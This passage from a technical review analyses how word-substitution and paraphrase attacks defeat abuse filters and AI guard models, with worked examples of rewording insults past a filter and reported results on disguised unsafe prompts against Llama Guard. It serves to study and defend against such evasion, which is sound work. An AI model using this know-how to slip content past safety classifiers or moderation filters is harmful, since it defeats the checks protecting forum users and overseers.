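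Limits this strict also exclude some valid changes. Hauser and colleagues point out that readers accepted many substitutions with lower similarity scores. They tried intermediate limits and corrected a flaw in TextFooler, which compared each new version of a text with the previous version instead of the original, so that the text could drift a long way in small steps. The accuracy figures again follow from their success rates:

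| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | BERT's accuracy on AG News (clean 94.6%) | BERT's accuracy on Yelp (clean 97.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 11% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 71% | 49% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 73% | 56% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 84% | 73% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 87% | 87% |

The second row uses TextFooler's original limits, and the correction alone raises accuracy on AG News from 14% to 71%. So BERT loses somewhere between 5 and 50 points, depending on the limits, when word substitutions stay close to the original meaning. Neither group asked readers to label the altered texts, so the loss could be higher on texts that keep their label but not their exact meaning.

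The 2025 results have not had the same scrutiny. Furniturewala and Zubiaga report no human check of whether their altered comments kept the correct label. Sultana and colleagues used Llama, a language model, to score how similar each altered text was to its original. When they inspected some by hand, they found that many hateful and toxic texts had become milder, and that some altered spam messages contained only fragments of the original even though Llama had rated them as similar. The success rate against GPT-4o was highest for hate speech (97%) and lowest for the two spam datasets (47% and 52%). Part of that difference may arise because toning down a hateful remark can easily change its correct label. The method used by Sultana and colleagues can also restructure whole sentences, so checking individual word substitutions is not enough. Readers would have to judge each complete text, using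 the same written definition of hate or spam that the model was given.

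## Do the stability assumptions hold when the writer is an adversary?

Hauser and colleagues attacked classifiers whose labeled training text was the same kind as the test text. A filter adapted to a new forum also depends on assumptions about how the old and new forums are related, and a writer who wants to get abuse past the filter can break most of them. The only one that largely holds is that a comment, read in full, has the same correct label wherever it appears, but this doesn't help a filter that only counts kinds of words.

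### What the writer controls

A writer chooses the wording of their own comments but can't edit the labelled source comments or what other members post. Rewording therefore changes p(x | abusive), the mix of texts in the abusive class, but not p(x | acceptable). Only the column for abusive comments changes in MTrick's table S, which records how heavily each class uses each word cluster.

Two things limit how far an adversarial writer can change a message. The message must keep its purpose, so the person insulted still has to recognise the insult, and a reader of spam still has to understand what is for sale. Rewording also takes time and failed attempts, and it can weaken the message. Many of the hateful texts that Sultana and colleagues altered became milder, which would be a drawback for a writer who wanted to hurt somebody.

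### Replacing two insults

In the earlier worked example, insults made up 60% of the words in abusive comments and 10% of the words in acceptable ones. A five-word comment with three insults scored 3.75, a 98% probability of abuse. Suppose the writer replaces two of the insults with words from outside the insult cluster. With the old associations, the score is

ln 6 + 4 · ln(0.4/0.9) = 1.79 − 3.24 = −1.45

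This is a 19% probability of abuse, so the comment passes.

Suppose the owner finds out, labels some of the reworded comments and corrects the table. One word in five is now an insult, so the insult cluster's share of abusive text is 0.2 instead of 0.6:

ln(0.2/0.1) + 4 · ln(0.8/0.9) = 0.69 − 0.47 = 0.22

The comment is now just above the threshold, with a 56% probability of abuse, assuming half of all comments are abusive. If only 2% are, the same evidence raises the probability from 2% to 2.5%.

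The correction also causes false alarms. The old filter flags five-word comments with at least two insults. If words occur independently, it catches 91% of the original abuse but only 26% of the reworded abuse, and flags 8% of acceptable comments. The corrected filter flags any comment with at least one insult, so it catches 67% of the reworded abuse but also flags 41% of acceptable comments. If the two classes are equally common, no filter that uses only these two clusters can make fewer errors.

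Correct associations can't restore evidence that the writer has removed. A comment reworded this way would need about 85 words to provide as much evidence as the original five. This result applies only to filters that rely on the clusters, because a classifier that reads the whole comment may have other evidence, such as who the comment addresses and what it accuses them of.

### How adaptation mistakes abuse for acceptable text

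An owner without target labels has to rely on adaptation, and a method that keeps S fixed will explain the reworded comments as mostly acceptable. It describes each comment as a mixture of the two classes. If g is the abusive share of the mixture, a comment in which 20% of the words are insults must satisfy

0.6 · g + 0.1 · (1 − g) = 0.2

which gives g = 0.2. The method therefore treats the comment as 20% abusive and 80% acceptable, and labels it acceptable. If half of the forum's comments are reworded abuse and the rest are acceptable, insults make up 15% of all words. The same calculation then puts the share of abuse at 10%, when it is really 50%.

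MTrick doesn't keep S entirely fixed, because target documents help determine it. But the old S already fits the labelled source comments and exactly fits the cluster proportions of the reworded comments, so a different S would not reduce the error.

MTrick could instead move the replacement words into the insult cluster, as it can with unfamiliar insults on a new forum. This works if the replacements appear only in abuse. If they also appear in acceptable comments, moving them would raise the insult cluster's share of acceptable text above the 10% in S and worsen the fit.

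Other adaptation methods have a similar problem. Domain-adversarial training aligns target features with source features, so it is unlikely to move a reworded comment whose features already match those of acceptable source comments.

Retraining a filter on its own predictions, as Ionescu and Butnaru did with product reviews, can weaken it. Reworded abuse that the filter has passed would enter the training set labelled "acceptable". If it made up half of the comments with that label, 15% of the words in that class would be insults. The original comment, with all three insults, would then score 2.65 instead of 3.75, so the filter would be weaker even against abuse that nobody had reworded.

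### A target domain that depends on the classifier

In ordinary domain adaptation, the target distribution is the same whichever classifier the owner chooses. With an adaptive attacker it isn't. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Model Transferability with Responsive Decision Subjects*, write the target distribution as D(h), the distribution that results from deploying classifier h. They define the induced risk as

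Err_D(h)(h) = probability, for a text and label drawn from D(h), that h(x) ≠ y

The classifier h appears twice because it both makes the predictions and influences which texts it receives.

Dalvi and colleagues treated adversarial classification as a game with costs in 2004. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues introduced a more general quantity, performative risk, which is a model's average loss on the data that its own deployment produces. It also covers unintended changes in the data. *Stochastic optimization with decision-dependent distributions* (2020) gives the example of a bank whose loan decisions affect applicants' later credit scores even if no applicant tries to manipulate them.

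To predict D(h), one needs a model of how people respond. Chen and colleagues use a standard one, in which a person with features x changes them to the x′ that maximises

u(x, x′) = h(x′) − h(x) − c(x, x′)

Here h is +1 for an acceptance and −1 for a rejection, and c is the cost of the change. Turning a rejection into an acceptance gains a person 2, so they make the change only if c is at most 2.

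Suppose that replacing one insult lowers an abusive writer's payoff by 0.8, and that the writer will accept a loss of 1.6 for two replacements to get past the filter but not a loss of 2.4 for three. Assume that every abusive writer knows the filter's rule, makes as few replacements as necessary, and posts the original comment if passing would take more than two. The filter that flags comments with at least two insults then catches only 34% of abuse, down from 91%. If abusive and non-abusive comments are equally common, its overall error rises from 8% to 37%.

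The owner might respond by labelling the latest comments and choosing the best new rule for them. If the owner always chooses a minimum number of insults, the rules go round in a circle:

| Rule: flag comments with at least | Error on the latest comments, when the owner chooses the rule | Error after writers respond |
|---|---|---|
| Two insults | 8% | 37% |
| One insult | 21% | 36% |
| Three insults | 16% | 47% |
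| Two insults | 8% | 37% |

Each rule is the best one for the comments the owner has just labelled but does much worse once writers respond. Flagging comments with at least one insult works best in the long run, although its error is still 36% and it flags 41% of acceptable comments. The owner would have to keep this rule even though the latest labels favoured another.

Researchers in performative prediction look for a stable model, one that is optimal for the distribution it induces. Repeated retraining is one way to find it. Chen and colleagues note that guarantees for such methods usually require assumptions about how the distribution responds, or several rounds of deployment. *Stochastic optimization with decision-dependent distributions* assumes, for example, that a small change in the decision produces only a small change in the distribution. The forum example violates this assumption,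 because a slight change in the threshold can make every abusive writer replace one more word or give up. Real writers differ in what they know and how much effort they will make, so their combined response is probably smoother.

The response can also change how common abuse is. Chen and colleagues describe a model in which a class grows if its members do better than average and shrinks if they do worse. Suppose a class does well when its comments get past the filter, and half of all comments are abusive at first. If nobody rewords anything, the filter cuts the abusive share to 9% in one round. If writers reword as described, the share falls only to 42%.

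### Unchanged labels

Rewording that keeps a message's purpose leaves p(y | x) unchanged when x is the full text, but it can greatly change the label probabilities given the features that a filter uses. In the example, a five-word comment with exactly one insult has a 19% probability of being abusive before writers respond to the two-insult rule. Afterwards the probability is 67%, because many abusive writers have reduced their comments to one insult, so the same feature value now indicates the opposite class.

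This matters for applying guarantees from other fields. Chen and colleagues consider people whose changed features may reflect a real change in what the classifier is trying to predict. Someone who learns more in order to pass a test really is better qualified, for instance. They assume that the relation between features and label stays the same, and for a simple model with one feature they obtain

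extra error ≤ √( (2B/3) · Err_S(h*) )

B is the most that a person will spend on a change. The classifier h* has the lowest induced risk, and Err_S(h*) is its error on the source. The extra error is the induced risk of the best source classifier minus that of h*. If B is 0.1 and Err_S(h*) is 8%, the extra error is at most 7.3 points.

An abusive writer who replaces two insults is no less abusive, so this bound doesn't apply to the insult count. Chen and colleagues contrast their assumption with the usual one in strategic classification research, that people change their features but not their true label. The usual assumption fits the forum better.

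### Overlap and a small λ

Reweighting source comments to resemble the target requires overlap, meaning that every kind of target comment also occurs in the source. A writer can violate this requirement by using wording that never appears in the source, since no weight can make up for missing examples. A filter can fail even with overlap, because reworded abuse may resemble source comments that are nearly all acceptable, and reweighting then gives those comments more influence.

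The forum example shows that overlap alone does not keep error low. After writers respond to the two-insult rule, comments with one insult are 2.4 times as common as before, and no other kind has become more common. This satisfies the relaxed alignment condition of Wu and colleagues with β = 1.42. If the features still had the same relation to the labels, the filter's error could rise from 8% to at most 20%. It rises to 37% because that relation has changed.

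A small λ means that one classifier does well on both source and target. If filters can use only the number of insults, λ is 0.17 when nobody rewords and 0.42 after writers respond to the two-insult rule. If filters can use the whole text, λ may stay small, because a careful reader could label both the original and the reworded comments correctly. But this larger class of filters also contains many more pairs that agree on the source and disagree on the target, which tends to raise the divergence term of the error bound.

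Chen and colleagues show that the ordinary bound still holds with D(h) as the target. For the two-insult rule, the source error is 0.08, half the divergence is 0.29 and λ is 0.42, so the induced error is at most 0.79. The bound is correct but not much use, since the actual error is 0.37.

When the target depends on the classifier, a small λ means that some classifier h* does well on comments that writers have reworded to get past h. If the owner deploys h* instead, writers will reword their comments to get past h*. The one-insult rule's error, for example, is 21% on comments reworded to get past the two-insult rule, but rises to 36% on comments reworded to get past the one-insult rule itself.

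### Unlabelled text that is out of date

Adaptation also assumes that the unlabelled target text is a fair sample of the text the classifier will receive. Text collected before deployment can't show how writers will respond to the finished filter. Chen and colleagues give this as one reason to study how well a model transfers before searching for the best model. They tested their bounds on transfer with simulated data and with more than 300,000 credit records, but in both cases they had to simulate people's responses.

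Collecting fresh text after deployment helps only while writers keep the same tactics. It also gives them some influence over the adaptation, because anyone who can post on the forum can contribute to the unlabelled sample. Sampling text from before the filter existed avoids this influence but leaves out the new wording.

### Attacks on adapted text classifiers

Many experiments that combine adaptation with attacks use images, but Luo, Guo and colleagues (2022) used text in *Mere Contrastive Learning for Cross-Domain Sentiment Analysis*. They trained two classifiers, an ordinary BERT and COBE, on Amazon book reviews and tested them on 200 kitchen reviews altered by TextFooler, the word-substitution program described earlier. COBE learns to give reviews similar features if they share a label and dissimilar features if they don't. It then labels a new review by a weighted vote of the three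 most similar training reviews.

| Classifier trained on book reviews | Accuracy on ordinary kitchen reviews | Accuracy on altered kitchen reviews |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 89.1% | 71.5% |
| COBE | 92.9% | 78.0% |

Both lost 15 to 18 points. COBE's lead on altered reviews is 13 reviews out of 200, so chance may explain much of it. COBE already led by about 4 points on ordinary reviews.

The test probably understates the danger. If Luo and colleagues had used successful attacks on the BERT classifier in the table, that classifier would have got nearly all 200 reviews wrong. The altered reviews were probably tailored to some other model, and earlier results for Llama Guard 2 showed how much weaker attacks can be against a model they weren't designed for. Luo and colleagues also trained a domain-adversarial version of BERT but did not report its accuracy on the altered reviews, so their experiment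 doesn't show whether making domains look alike helps or hurts under attack.

### Attacks on adapted image classifiers

Image experiments test domain-adversarial training directly. The attacker usually has full access to the network and changes every pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice. This is a special case of a classifier-dependent target, in which the attacker can freely make any change within a fixed limit but none beyond it. Robust accuracy is then one minus the induced risk.

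In *DART*, Wang, Hazimeh and colleagues (2024) tested domain-adversarial networks on 46 pairs of source and target. They used AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, and limited changes in pixel brightness to 2 steps on the usual 255-step scale. On VisDA, which consists of computer-generated images and real photographs, accuracy fell from 73.0% to 0.0%, averaged over transfer in both directions. It fell from 57.4% to 0.4% on Office-Home, a collection of everyday objects in four styles, and from 81.1% to 3.6% on PACS, which includes photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Accuracy on Digits fell much less, from 69.9% to 53.4%.

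Weaker attacks did less damage. Zhang, Zhou and Zhang (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Adaption to Adversarial Attacks*, found that their smallest changes lowered performance by no more than about 10% in nearly all cases. Their attack used the network's own predictions in place of the true target labels. They also found that CDAN, an improved form of domain-adversarial training, lost less accuracy than the original, and suggested that better transfer brings better robustness. But under a stronger attack, in the experiments described next, both methods fell to 0% on VisDA, although CDAN was almost 3 points more accurate on unaltered images.

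Zhang, Chao and Yan (2020), in *Robustified Domain Adaptation*, offer one explanation of why adapted networks are vulnerable. Adaptation brings the two domains close together but leaves a slight difference, which an attacker can exploit even if the network is robust on the source. This can't be the whole explanation, since attacks also defeat networks trained and tested on a single domain.

### Does robustness carry over?

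Adversarial training, or training on inputs altered to cause errors, normally needs the correct labels. A natural plan is therefore to make the network robust on labelled data and hope that the robustness transfers to unlabelled data.

Awais, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, tried this with pretraining. They started from networks that had been through adversarial training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then adapted them to new domains in the usual way. They expected little benefit, because adaptation changes the whole network and might erase its robustness. The results on VisDA, in per cent, were better than that:

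| Adaptation method | Ordinary pretraining: clean accuracy | Ordinary pretraining: robust accuracy | Robust pretraining: clean accuracy | Robust pretraining: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, source images only | 43.1 | 0.0 | 25.7 | 6.6 |
| Domain-adversarial | 71.3 | 0.0 | 65.8 | 38.2 |
| CDAN | 74.2 | 0.0 | 68.0 | 41.7 |
| DAN | 61.8 | 0.0 | 42.2 | 22.1 |

With ordinary pretraining, adaptation raised clean accuracy by up to 31 points but left robust accuracy at zero. With robust pretraining, it also raised robust accuracy, from 6.6% to as much as 41.7%. Robust pretraining and adaptation appear to help each other, since robust features are of little use in a network that can't recognise the target images. The gain in robustness came with a drop in clean accuracy of about 6 points for the domain-adversarial methods and almost 20 for DAN, which matches feature statistics without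 a second network.

Evidence from text is less encouraging. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) pretrained a network to resist altered text from DBpedia, a collection about Wikipedia topics, and then trained it on ordinary labelled film reviews. The TextFooler attack's success rate fell from 98.7% to 92.3%, so the classifier was still easy to evade, even though the labelled reviews made this test easier than unsupervised adaptation. Pretraining on text from the same domain as the final task gave more robustness.

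Adversarial training on the labelled source also transfers weakly. Lo and Patel (2022), in *Exploring Adversarially Robust Training for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, added it to a domain-adversarial network on VisDA. Accuracy rose from 21.2% to 27.1% against a one-step attack and from 0% to only 13% against a 20-step attack, while accuracy on clean images fell from 73.2% to 62.9%.

Training directly on altered target images requires labels, which the network has to predict. Lo and Patel tried this with predictions from an adapted network. Robust accuracy was again 27.1% against the one-step attack, and clean accuracy fell to 33.1%, which they blame on errors in the predicted labels. Wang and colleagues also used predicted labels and reached 77.7% clean accuracy and 69.6% robust accuracy on the same image collection, but they allowed smaller changes to the images, left out the labelled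 source images at this stage, and used labelled target images to choose the best model. Predicted labels can evidently work well, but the results depend heavily on the details of the training.

### The bound behind DART

DART, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, starts from a version of the error bound for altered targets:

L_adv(h; T) ≤ L(h; S) + max over permitted alterations of { d(S, T̃) + 2 · γ(S, T̃) } + ε

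L(h; S) is the error on unaltered source examples, and L_adv(h; T) is the error on the target when an attacker picks the worst permitted version of every example. T̃ is an altered copy of the target sample, and d is the divergence between it and the source. γ has the same role as λ, but for these two samples. The last term, ε, accounts for limited sample size and shrinks as the samples grow.

The ordinary bound requires the source and target to be close and to share a good classifier. This one requires both for every altered version of the target that the attacker could produce. Like λ, γ depends on target labels, and Wang and colleagues point out that γ may be larger under attack. If a network keeps only features that an attacker can change freely, there may be an altered target for which no last layer works on both domains.

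The bound can easily be too loose to use. For the forum filter that flags comments with at least two insults, the source error is 0.08, the divergence after writers respond is 0.58 and γ is 0.42. The bound is then 0.08 + 0.58 + 2 · 0.42 = 1.50, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The bound is more useful as a guide to what training should control.

DART tries to control all three terms. It repeatedly alters the target images so as to increase both the difference from the source and the errors relative to predicted labels, then trains the network to reduce them. It updates the network that supplies the predicted labels whenever a check shows that accuracy on the target has improved. These were the results on VisDA:

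| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial, no defence | 73.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training on source images only | 36.2% | 28.5% |
| Domain-adversarial, with altered source images | 57.2% | 33.2% |
| Adversarial training on target images with predicted labels | 77.7% | 69.6% |
| DART, with unaltered source images | 78.4% | 71.3% |

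Most of the improvement comes from training on altered target images with predicted labels, and DART adds less than 2 points to that. Its advantage was larger on digits, where it reached 74.4% robust accuracy compared with 68.6%. It had no advantage on Office-Home, where both methods reached about 40%.

Wang and colleagues also tested DART with parts removed. When they trained on house numbers and tested on handwritten digits, robust accuracy was 98.2% for the full method, 81.2% without the term that uses predicted labels, and 90.8% without the domain-adversarial term. When they trained on photographs and tested on sketches, the corresponding figures were 79.5%, 60.6% and 76.1%. Making the domains look alike was therefore not enough without an estimate of the target labels, which λ and γ depend on.

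Desale, Mishra and Sinha (2026) make larger claims for a newer method in *A Step Towards Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*. They start from CLIP, a model pretrained on images paired with text, and use adversarial training on the source data. They then add target images whose predicted labels have high confidence. They report robust accuracy gains over earlier methods of 34.5% on Office-Home, 7.5% on VisDA and 5.4% on PACS. Office-Home accounts for most of the 15.8% average gain, and some of the gain may come from CLIP's pretraining.

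### What the image results cannot show about text

These experiments show that ordinary adaptation doesn't reliably protect against an attacker, and that using predicted labels can provide much of the missing protection. They don't measure how accurate a forum filter would be. A tiny change to every pixel almost never changes what an image shows, whereas replacing a few words can change a text's correct label. The limits on pixel changes also have no obvious equivalent in text, because a writer may rewrite an entire sentence as long as it still serves its purpose.

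The networks learned from unlabelled target images that had not been altered, so DART can predict the label of a clean photograph, alter the photograph and train the network to give it the same label. A forum's unlabelled comments, however, may already include abuse reworded to get past the filter. The filter is likely to label those comments "acceptable", and training it to keep that label under further rewording would make the error more stable.

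Wang and colleagues also tuned every method on a small set of labelled target images, and describe the results as an upper limit on what would be possible without such labels. A forum owner could label a similar set of comments, but it would become less useful as writers changed their wording. The image attackers responded to each finished network, so the tests include one round of adaptation. They don't include a further round in which the owner retrains on the altered inputs and the attacker responds again, which is where the cycle in the forum example began.

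## Which defences help, and against which kind of change?

A forum owner who expects rewording can train the filter on reworded comments, prove that certain changes cannot alter its decisions, look for signs that someone has altered a comment, or keep updating the filter as writers change tactics. Each defence works against some changes and not others, so a reported gain means little unless we know how the researchers tested it. Most tests use fixed attacks, which are either ready-made sets of altered texts or standard programs that search each classifier for weaknesses in the same way whatever the defence. Few use an adaptive attacker, who tailors the attack to the defence, and some measure only natural variation in wording.

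### Training on altered text

Adversarial training adds altered copies of the training texts and gives each copy the label of its original. The classifier h then minimises

(1 − α) · average of ℓ(h(x), y) + α · average of ℓ(h(x̃), y)

where x̃ is an altered copy of text x, ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer, and α sets how much the altered copies count. With α = 0 this is ordinary training.

The copies can be real sentences, produced by swapping words or by asking a language model to paraphrase. Another method takes less computation. It alters the features, the list of numbers that represents a text, by moving them a short distance in the direction that most increases the penalty. This requires no new sentence, but the new numbers may not correspond to any sentence a person could write.

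Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) compared several defences against word substitution in *S-GBT*, including two kinds of adversarial training. An ordinary recurrent network (an older type that reads one word at a time) labelled 89.1% of film reviews correctly, but only 0.2% of a sample after the PWWS program had replaced words with synonyms. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 72.2% with one method and 74.2% with the other, and lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews to 85.1% and 84.3%. The gains are large, but the networks had trained on much the same kind of change as the attack used.

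Training a model against one kind of change protects it less reliably against other kinds. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested models that score texts, such as those that rank search results. Training on word swaps consistently helped against word swaps, but not reliably against content inserted into a text. Training on inserted content helped most against insertions and usually less against swaps. Training on paraphrases gave weak and inconsistent gains, and sometimes made the ranking models easier to mislead.

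Paraphrase training did much better in *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026), which concerns detectors of text written partly by AI. Detectors trained only on unaltered text got much worse when a program paraphrased the test texts. Detectors trained on texts paraphrased once held up at every paraphrasing strength tested, and a second round added little. This result is compatible with the previous one because here the training and test changes were both paraphrases.

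Knowing an attack in advance doesn't always make it easy to defend against. In the competition described in *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025), teams knew the fixed set of alterations that would be applied to machine-written text, and the two best detectors caught 97.7% of that text overall. Paraphrases and synonym changes were still among the hardest alterations, with detection rates of around 61%, even though participants had the code that produced them.

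### Consistent scores for natural paraphrases

People also reword things without trying to evade a classifier. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six guard models, which judge whether an AI system's response is safe. They had a language model paraphrase each response, used the same model to discard paraphrases that changed the meaning, and counted how often at least one paraphrase reversed the guard's verdict. The larger Llama Guard 3 reversed its verdict on half the responses it had confidently called unsafe and on 0.25% of those it had confidently called safe.

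Their remedy requires no human labels. The guard scores all n versions of a response, a rule combines the scores into a target p̂, and training minimises

(1/n) · Σ |pᵢ − p̂|

where pᵢ is the score for version i. The choice of target matters a lot. Using the mean made verdicts very consistent, partly because the guards drifted towards calling everything safe, and accuracy on a separate benchmark fell by about a point. Pinneri and Louizos instead set the target according to which side of the distribution had outliers. If a few paraphrases scored as much safer than the rest, for example, the target stayed near the less safe majority. For the larger Llama Guard 3, the average rate of reversals fell from 44.5% to 24.7%, and benchmark accuracy rose from 72.5% to 74.5%.

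On four writing styles absent from training, such as legal language, reversals of that guard's confident "unsafe" verdicts fell from 58% to 37%, but reversals of its confident "safe" verdicts rose from 6% to 10%. None of these tests used paraphrases chosen to mislead the guards, so they don't show how well the guards would withstand an attacker.

### What a certificate promises

Even if a search finds no rewording that fools a classifier h, one may still exist. A certificate rules this out within a set B(x) of permitted rewordings of a text x, by guaranteeing that h(x′) = h(x) for every x′ in B(x). It doesn't cover rewordings outside B(x) or show that h(x) is the correct label.

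For a filter that adds up word weights, a certificate takes only a few additions. Suppose a five-word abusive comment contains three insults, and each of the five words has eight listed synonyms. There are 9⁵ = 59,049 versions, counting the original words. If no listed substitute for an insult has a weight below 1.0, and none for an ordinary word has a weight below −0.9, the lowest possible score is

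3 · 1.0 − 2 · 0.9 = 1.2

This is above zero, so the filter flags all 59,049 versions.

Interval bound propagation extends the idea to neural networks. It replaces each word with a range of numbers wide enough to cover all its listed synonyms, then calculates, layer by layer, the smallest and largest values each feature can take. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is higher than the highest possible score for any other, the text has a certificate. The calculated ranges are often too wide, because the method treats features as if they varied independently. Training the network to keep them narrow lowers its accuracy. In Bouri and colleagues' comparison, a convolutional network (one that looks for patterns in short runs of words) trained this way had a clean accuracy of 81.7% on film reviews, down from 89.7%.

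A certificate for listed synonyms doesn't cover free paraphrase. In the earlier worked example, a writer got a comment past the filter by replacing two of its three insults with words from outside the insult cluster. If those words aren't on the synonym list, the reworded comment is outside B(x), and the filter can accept it without contradicting the certificate. A version that adds a word or turns the insult into a question is also outside B(x). Bouri and colleagues acknowledge that many certified defences assume access to the attacker's synonym list, which is often unrealistic, and that their own method covers only changes that keep the number of words the same.

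The list of substitutes can also be too broad. Bouri and colleagues use each word's nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors, but readers in earlier studies judged that most substitutions chosen by similar measures changed the meaning. If a listed substitute turns an insult into a harmless remark, the certificate guarantees that the filter will still flag the remark.

### Certificates from random masking

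Another kind of certificate needs no synonym list. The program makes many copies of a comment, hides a random selection of words in each, and lets the classifier vote on the copies. An attacker who changes r of the n words can affect only copies in which at least one changed word is visible. If each copy shows k words, the share of copies that can change their vote is

Δ = 1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

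where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n.

If a classifier labels 85% of the copies of a 20-word comment "abusive", with two words visible in each copy, changing three words can affect 28.4% of the copies. At least 56.6% would still be labelled "abusive", so the majority label would stay the same. Changing four words can affect 36.8%, which could leave only 48.2%. The comment is therefore certified against any three replacements, whatever the new words are. Hiding more words protects against more changes but gives the classifier less text to use.

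*CluCERT* (2025) uses a variant that replaces the hidden words with similar ones before the vote. *AdaptDel* (2025) instead deletes words at random, which certifies the classifier against a limited number of insertions, deletions and replacements. A paraphrase that changes most of a sentence would still exceed any small limit on edits.

Because the program can try only a sample of copies, such certificates hold with high probability rather than certainty. Sampling is also slow. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes a substitute that needs less computation than its baseline, which runs the model about 2,000 times. That many runs may be acceptable for one disputed comment but are impractical for every comment on a busy forum.

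### The growth-bound method

S-GBT, the method proposed by Bouri and colleagues, limits how quickly a network's outputs can change. The matrix M contains an upper limit on the slope of each output with respect to each input number. The table T contains limits on how fast those slopes can themselves change. If a substitution changes input number j by δⱼ, output i can change by at most

Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ · |δⱼ| + ½ · Σⱼ Σₖ Tᵢⱼₖ · |δⱼ| · |δₖ|

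Suppose a score is 1.2 above the threshold and only one input number changes, by 0.5. With a slope limit of 1 and a limit of 0.8 on the change in slope, the score can move by at most 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, so the classification does not change. Real substitutions change many numbers at once (300 per word in these experiments), so the limit on how far the score can move grows quickly.

Training adds the entries of M and T to the penalty, which encourages the network to respond smoothly. An earlier method, GBM, penalised M alone. The extra term may improve training, but it loosens the guarantee. M already limits the slope at every point between the original and the altered input, so the first sum is a valid limit by itself.

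These are the results for the convolutional network, with PWWS as the attack:

| Training method | Film reviews: clean accuracy | Film reviews: under attack | Yahoo questions: clean accuracy | Yahoo questions: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.7% | 0.6% | 72.6% | 6.8% |
| Adversarial training (ATFL) | 85.0% | 63.6% | 72.5% | 62.5% |
| Adversarial training (ASCC) | 84.8% | 74.0% | 69.0% | 58.4% |
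| Interval bounds | 81.7% | 75.9% | 63.1% | 54.9% |
| GBM | 90.2% | 76.3% | 72.8% | 66.2% |
| S-GBT | 79.4% | 80.3% | 63.3% | 88.6% |

S-GBT's accuracy under attack is higher than its clean accuracy because Bouri and colleagues attacked only texts that the network had classified correctly. Multiplying the two figures gives the share of all texts that the network still classifies correctly under attack. On Yahoo questions this is 56% for S-GBT and 48% for GBM, so S-GBT's lead shrinks from 22 points to 8. On film reviews, S-GBT falls behind, with 64% against 69%. The recurrent network does better, since its clean accuracy on film reviews falls by only about a point.

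The comparison may have a further problem. None of the other methods scores higher under attack than on clean text, as we would expect if their figures covered all texts. If they do, the right comparison on Yahoo questions is between GBM's 66% and S-GBT's 56%, and S-GBT does worse.

Bouri and colleagues also report "90.7% certified robust accuracy" on Yahoo, but their results give the same number as accuracy under another attack program. A certified figure would be a lower limit on robust accuracy, whereas a figure from an attack is an upper limit. The experiments therefore use fixed attacks to test a network trained for certification, and they don't show how many texts have a certificate.

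### Detecting altered text

Instead of making the filter itself robust, the owner can add a detector that looks for tampering. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, use ELECTRA, a network whose pretraining consists of spotting words that another network has replaced. Their method works in four steps:

1. ELECTRA gives each word a probability of being a replacement.
2. The program hides the five most suspicious words.
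3. The classifier scores the text with and without those words.
4. The program squares the change in the classifier's confidence and flags the text if the result exceeds 0.09, which corresponds to a change of 0.3.

In one example, word substitutions led a classifier to label a sports story as science and technology with 63% confidence. Hiding the suspicious words raised the probability of "sports" to 98%. Hiding a few odd words in an ordinary text usually changes the classifier's output much less.

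Zhu and colleagues tested the detector on news stories, film reviews and Yelp reviews that four word-substitution programs had altered. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of unaltered texts, it caught between 96% and 100% of the altered ones in each of the 12 combinations of text type and program. One of the programs used Morris and colleagues' tighter limits on meaning and grammar, so the detector can also catch more careful changes.

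The method leaves the classifier's own accuracy unchanged, but false alarms are a serious problem. If 1% of comments have been altered, only about 9% of the comments it flags were actually altered. The owner could choose a stricter threshold, but the reported detection rates would no longer apply. The whole process took about four times as long as running the classifier alone.

The programs had altered the texts to fool an undefended BERT, without trying to get past the detector. An adaptive attacker would have to fool both, and these results don't show how hard that is. A fluent rewrite may contain no out-of-place words for the detector to find. Natural change could also cause false alarms, because ELECTRA may label a new slang insult as a replacement, and hiding it would lower the filter's confidence even though nobody had tampered with the comment.

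### Updating after deployment

The remaining option is to let the filter learn from new attacks as they appear. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this in *AdaptiveGuard* for a guard that screens prompts to an AI system. They first showed that a fixed guard can fail on unfamiliar formats. Llama Guard caught 72% of 100 plainly worded unsafe prompts, but only 50%, 20% and 12% when the same prompts were disguised in three different ways.

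AdaptiveGuard is a small language model that classifies each prompt and also measures how unusual it is. It compares the prompt's features with the average features of safe and unsafe training prompts, allowing for the normal spread of each feature. If the prompt is far from both averages, the system treats it as a new kind of attack and updates the model. The updates change only a small set of added parameters, so the model is less likely to lose what it learned earlier.

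The novelty check caught about 95% of 1,050 disguised prompts, and its published precision implies that it wrongly flagged about 3.5% of 954 ordinary ones. Some of this success may come from detecting length, because Yang and colleagues limited the ordinary training prompts to fewer than 100 characters and disguised prompts are often much longer.

Yang and colleagues then updated the guard on each of ten types of disguise and tested it on 50 further prompts of the same type. The guard typically reached its best detection rate after two updates. To check for forgetting, they measured F1 on the ordinary prompts after every update, and it stayed at about 85%. Updating all the model's parameters also let it detect all the new attacks, but F1 was only 80%.

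This check is useful but too weak on its own. Of the ordinary prompts, 640 were unsafe and 314 were safe. If F1 was calculated for the unsafe class, a guard that flagged every prompt would also score 80%. A forgetting check should therefore report missed attacks and false alarms separately.

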